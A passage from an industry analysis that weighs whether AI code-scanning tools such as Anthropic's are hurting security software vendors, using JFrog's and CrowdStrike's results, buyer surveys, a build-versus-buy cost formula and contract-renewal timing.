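Zscaler runs the kind of network gateway that Boyd of UBS thought AI developers were unlikely to build. CrowdStrike's managers evidently also expect the business to last, since they are giving up almost a sixth of the combined company to acquire it. Zscaler's shareholders will still be invested in the industry, because they will receive shares in another security company and will lose money if AI later harms it.

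The purchase is weaker evidence for Forrester's prediction that large companies would buy the specialists. Palo Alto Networks had bought CyberArk before the launch, so the big vendors were already combining. Zscaler is also a large company, not a small scanner vendor forced to sell.

### JFrog

JFrog's products are closer to Anthropic's tool than CrowdStrike's are, and its results improved by even more.

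| Measure | Quarter to September 2025 | Quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $137 million | $179.2 million |
| Cloud revenue | $63.4 million | $101.5 million |
| Growth in cloud revenue over a year | 50% | 60% |
| Net dollar retention | 118% | 124% |
| Customers with more than $1 million of ARR | 71 | 112 |
| Contracted future revenue | $508 million | $812 million |

The earlier figures come from JFrog, and the later ones come from *What JFrog (FROG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Rich, 2026). A net dollar retention of 124% means that customers who spent $100 a year ago now spend $124 on average, counting those who cancelled.

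JFrog's revenue rose 31% in the latest quarter, compared with 24% in the whole of 2025. It rose 28.7% in the quarter to June, according to StockStory's *JFrog (NASDAQ:FROG) Reports Strong Q2 CY2026, Stock Jumps 13.2%* (2026). In February, JFrog forecast 2026 revenue of $623 million to $628 million, or growth of 18%, as Earnings Whispers reported. By November it had raised the forecast to $680 million to $682 million, or growth of 28%. Some increase was likely, because JFrog's forecasts leave out what customers use beyond their contracted minimum. The operating loss shrank from $21.6 million to $1.8 million, according to Globes' *JFrog stock jumps to new record after Q3 results* (2026).

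Contracted future revenue rose by $304 million in a year. Up to a quarter of that could come from a single multi-year contract, worth $76 million, with a telecommunications company.

Ben Haim, JFrog's chief executive, says that AI agents write so much code that customers have more packages to store, move and secure. JFrog has not published figures on how much of its customers' usage comes from AI, but independent data support the first half of his claim. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) found in *The Customer Is the Builder* that developers sent 80% more code updates to the code-sharing site GitHub in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth had previously averaged 15% a year. About 90% of JFrog's extra revenue came from its cloud service, where heavier use means higher bills, while revenue from software that customers run themselves rose 6%.

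AI coding seems to have helped JFrog's storage business, which brought in most of its revenue. Investors don't yet have 2026 results for the security products that Anthropic might replace. Ben Haim plans to publish them at the end of the year, and until then investors have only the executives' description of healthy demand. JFrog's core security products earned about $37 million in 2025, or roughly $9 million a quarter. If their sales had halved by autumn 2026, JFrog's total revenue growth would have been only about three percentage points lower than if they had stayed the same, which would be hard to notice in a company growing at 31%.

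GitLab's total revenue is also a poor measure of demand for its code scanners. Palo Alto Networks' revenue since February includes CyberArk's, so anyone comparing it with 2025 would have to subtract CyberArk's share to see whether revenue from the older products had grown.

### The private code-scanning companies

Snyk, Checkmarx, Veracode and Black Duck could provide a much better test. The most useful figures would be their gross retention rates and renewal discounts for 2025 and 2026. All four companies are private, so they don't have to publish these figures, and they are more likely to announce good news than bad.

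Valuations of private companies are also slow to change, because the last one can stand until somebody buys new shares or the whole business. Veracode's last known price dates from 2022 and Black Duck's from 2024, so neither can reflect the launch of Claude Code Security in 2026. Forge's figure for Snyk is also its last valuation rather than a current market price.

Globes reported that Snyk planned to lay off 90 employees, but the number of layoffs does not show the reason for them. Snyk could be responding to lost scanner sales, trying to become profitable before a stock market listing, or using AI to do some of the employees' work.

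The specialists have at least changed their products. Checkmarx added AI models to its scanner in July, which suggests the company no longer thinks rules alone are enough to win customers. Checkmarx now has to pay to run those models, and customers may expect the AI analysis at no extra charge.

JFrog's growth should not reassure these companies' shareholders much. JFrog earns more when AI agents produce more packages. A scanner vendor may also benefit from more code to check, but only if customers don't have the coding agent check it instead.

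### Surveys of software buyers

The best-known survey figure for the threat comes from *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). In that survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because AI coding agents let it build its own version.

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of seniority between 4 May and 8 June 2026. It asked this question only of those whose organisations regularly used AI, and the results by industry cover around 1,330 people. The share was highest in technology, at 41%, followed by healthcare at 39%. Only 47 people in healthcare answered, so the true figure for that industry could easily be more than ten percentage points higher or lower. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in findings that make the technology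 look important.

The 32% covers software of every kind, and McKinsey did not ask about security products separately. Choosing not to buy one small feature counts as much as turning down a large contract. Malo and colleagues point out that the survey also doesn't measure how much spending vendors lost, or whether the in-house tools worked and stayed in use. Unlike a cancellation, a decision against a new purchase would slow a vendor's growth without lowering its retention of existing spending.

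Malo and colleagues also describe the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of the 13,338 respondents who described the software they built in-house, 77.3% made small scripts and 63% made internal tools for their team. Only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor. The respondents were developers who chose to take part, and many probably have no say in what their company buys. The 18.6% figure can't be compared directly with McKinsey's, but it suggests that most in-house building adds to bought software instead of replacing it.

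The consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed at least 500 senior decision-makers in the United States and found that many companies were building their own software. But most of the leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of the cost of using the models. In McKinsey's survey, about a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI. A company that replaces a vendor's scanner with its own AI agents pays for model use on every scan instead of paying the vendor.

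#### Why security may differ from other software

Malo and colleagues give a formula for the choice between building and buying. In simplified form, a company should build a tool when:

B + V + M + U + λF < P

B is the cost of writing the tool, V is the cost of checking that it works, M is the cost of moving to it, and U is the cost of hosting and maintaining it. λF is the expected cost of its failures, and P is the full cost of buying a product instead. The full version also accounts for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust.

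For most office software λF is small, because a home-made screen recorder that fails wastes an afternoon. For security software λF can outweigh everything else. Suppose a hypothetical company pays $200,000 a year for a code scanner, or $600,000 over three years. It could write, check and introduce its own for $100,000 and run it for $80,000 a year, which would total $340,000 and save $260,000. But if a break-in costs the company $10 million, the expected saving disappears if the home-made scanner raises the chance of one by 2.6 percentage points over the three years.

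The 32% figure therefore probably overstates how readily companies would build their own security tools. It is less informative about Claude Security, because customers buy that from Anthropic and don't have to write or maintain it. If Claude also finds more flaws than the old scanner, λF falls and becomes a reason to switch.

### How contracts delay losses

Customers who find a better product usually have to wait for their contracts to end before they can switch. Anthropic opened its scanner to all Enterprise customers on 30 April, six months before the end of CrowdStrike's latest quarter. If a scanner vendor's contracts expire evenly over time and one customer in five leaves when its contract ends, those departures will also be spread evenly over time.

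| Length of contracts | Share up for renewal in six months | ARR lost in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | one half | 10% |
| 2 years | one quarter | 5% |
| 3 years | one sixth | 3.3% |

Losing a fifth of its customers would seriously damage a vendor, but if they were on three-year contracts, only a sixth of that loss would show by the end of October. If the vendor added 5% in new sales over the same six months, it would still report growth.

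JFrog has $812 million of contracted future revenue, equal to about 14 months of sales at its 2026 rate. Okta's backlog, which passed $5 billion in its latest results, is about 1.7 times its revenue for the year to January 2026. Customers signed some of these contracts before they could have tried Anthropic's scanner, and will keep paying under them even if they have since changed their minds.

The delay is a weaker explanation for CrowdStrike's good results. Revenue reflects contracts signed over several years, but net new ARR depends on what customers signed, renewed or cancelled in a given quarter. It reached a record in each of the last two quarters, and gross retention rose among customers who could have left. JFrog's cloud customers can reduce their use above the contracted minimum at any time, but they have been using more. Neither company's customers seem to be waiting for a contract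 to end before they buy less.

Fears about the 2030s are harder to test this way, because Anthropic doesn't yet have a product that customers could buy instead of CrowdStrike's. Malo and colleagues argue that, in general, the ability to replace software grows before purchases visibly change. They expect prices to be affected first, since a customer who could credibly leave can demand a discount without leaving. In US national accounts, packaged products' share of software investment still rose from 46.3% in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, but those figures end before the launch.

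Malo and colleagues propose dates for checking their argument. By 2028, more than 18.6% of in-house builders should be replacing paid vendors. By 2031, the most exposed vendors should show pressure on prices, revenue or the number of users that customers pay for. If AI models keep improving and neither change appears, they would consider the strong form of their warning wrong. The argument could be tested sooner for code scanners, because by the spring of 2029 customers will have had to renew or drop most of the three-year contracts they held in April 2026.
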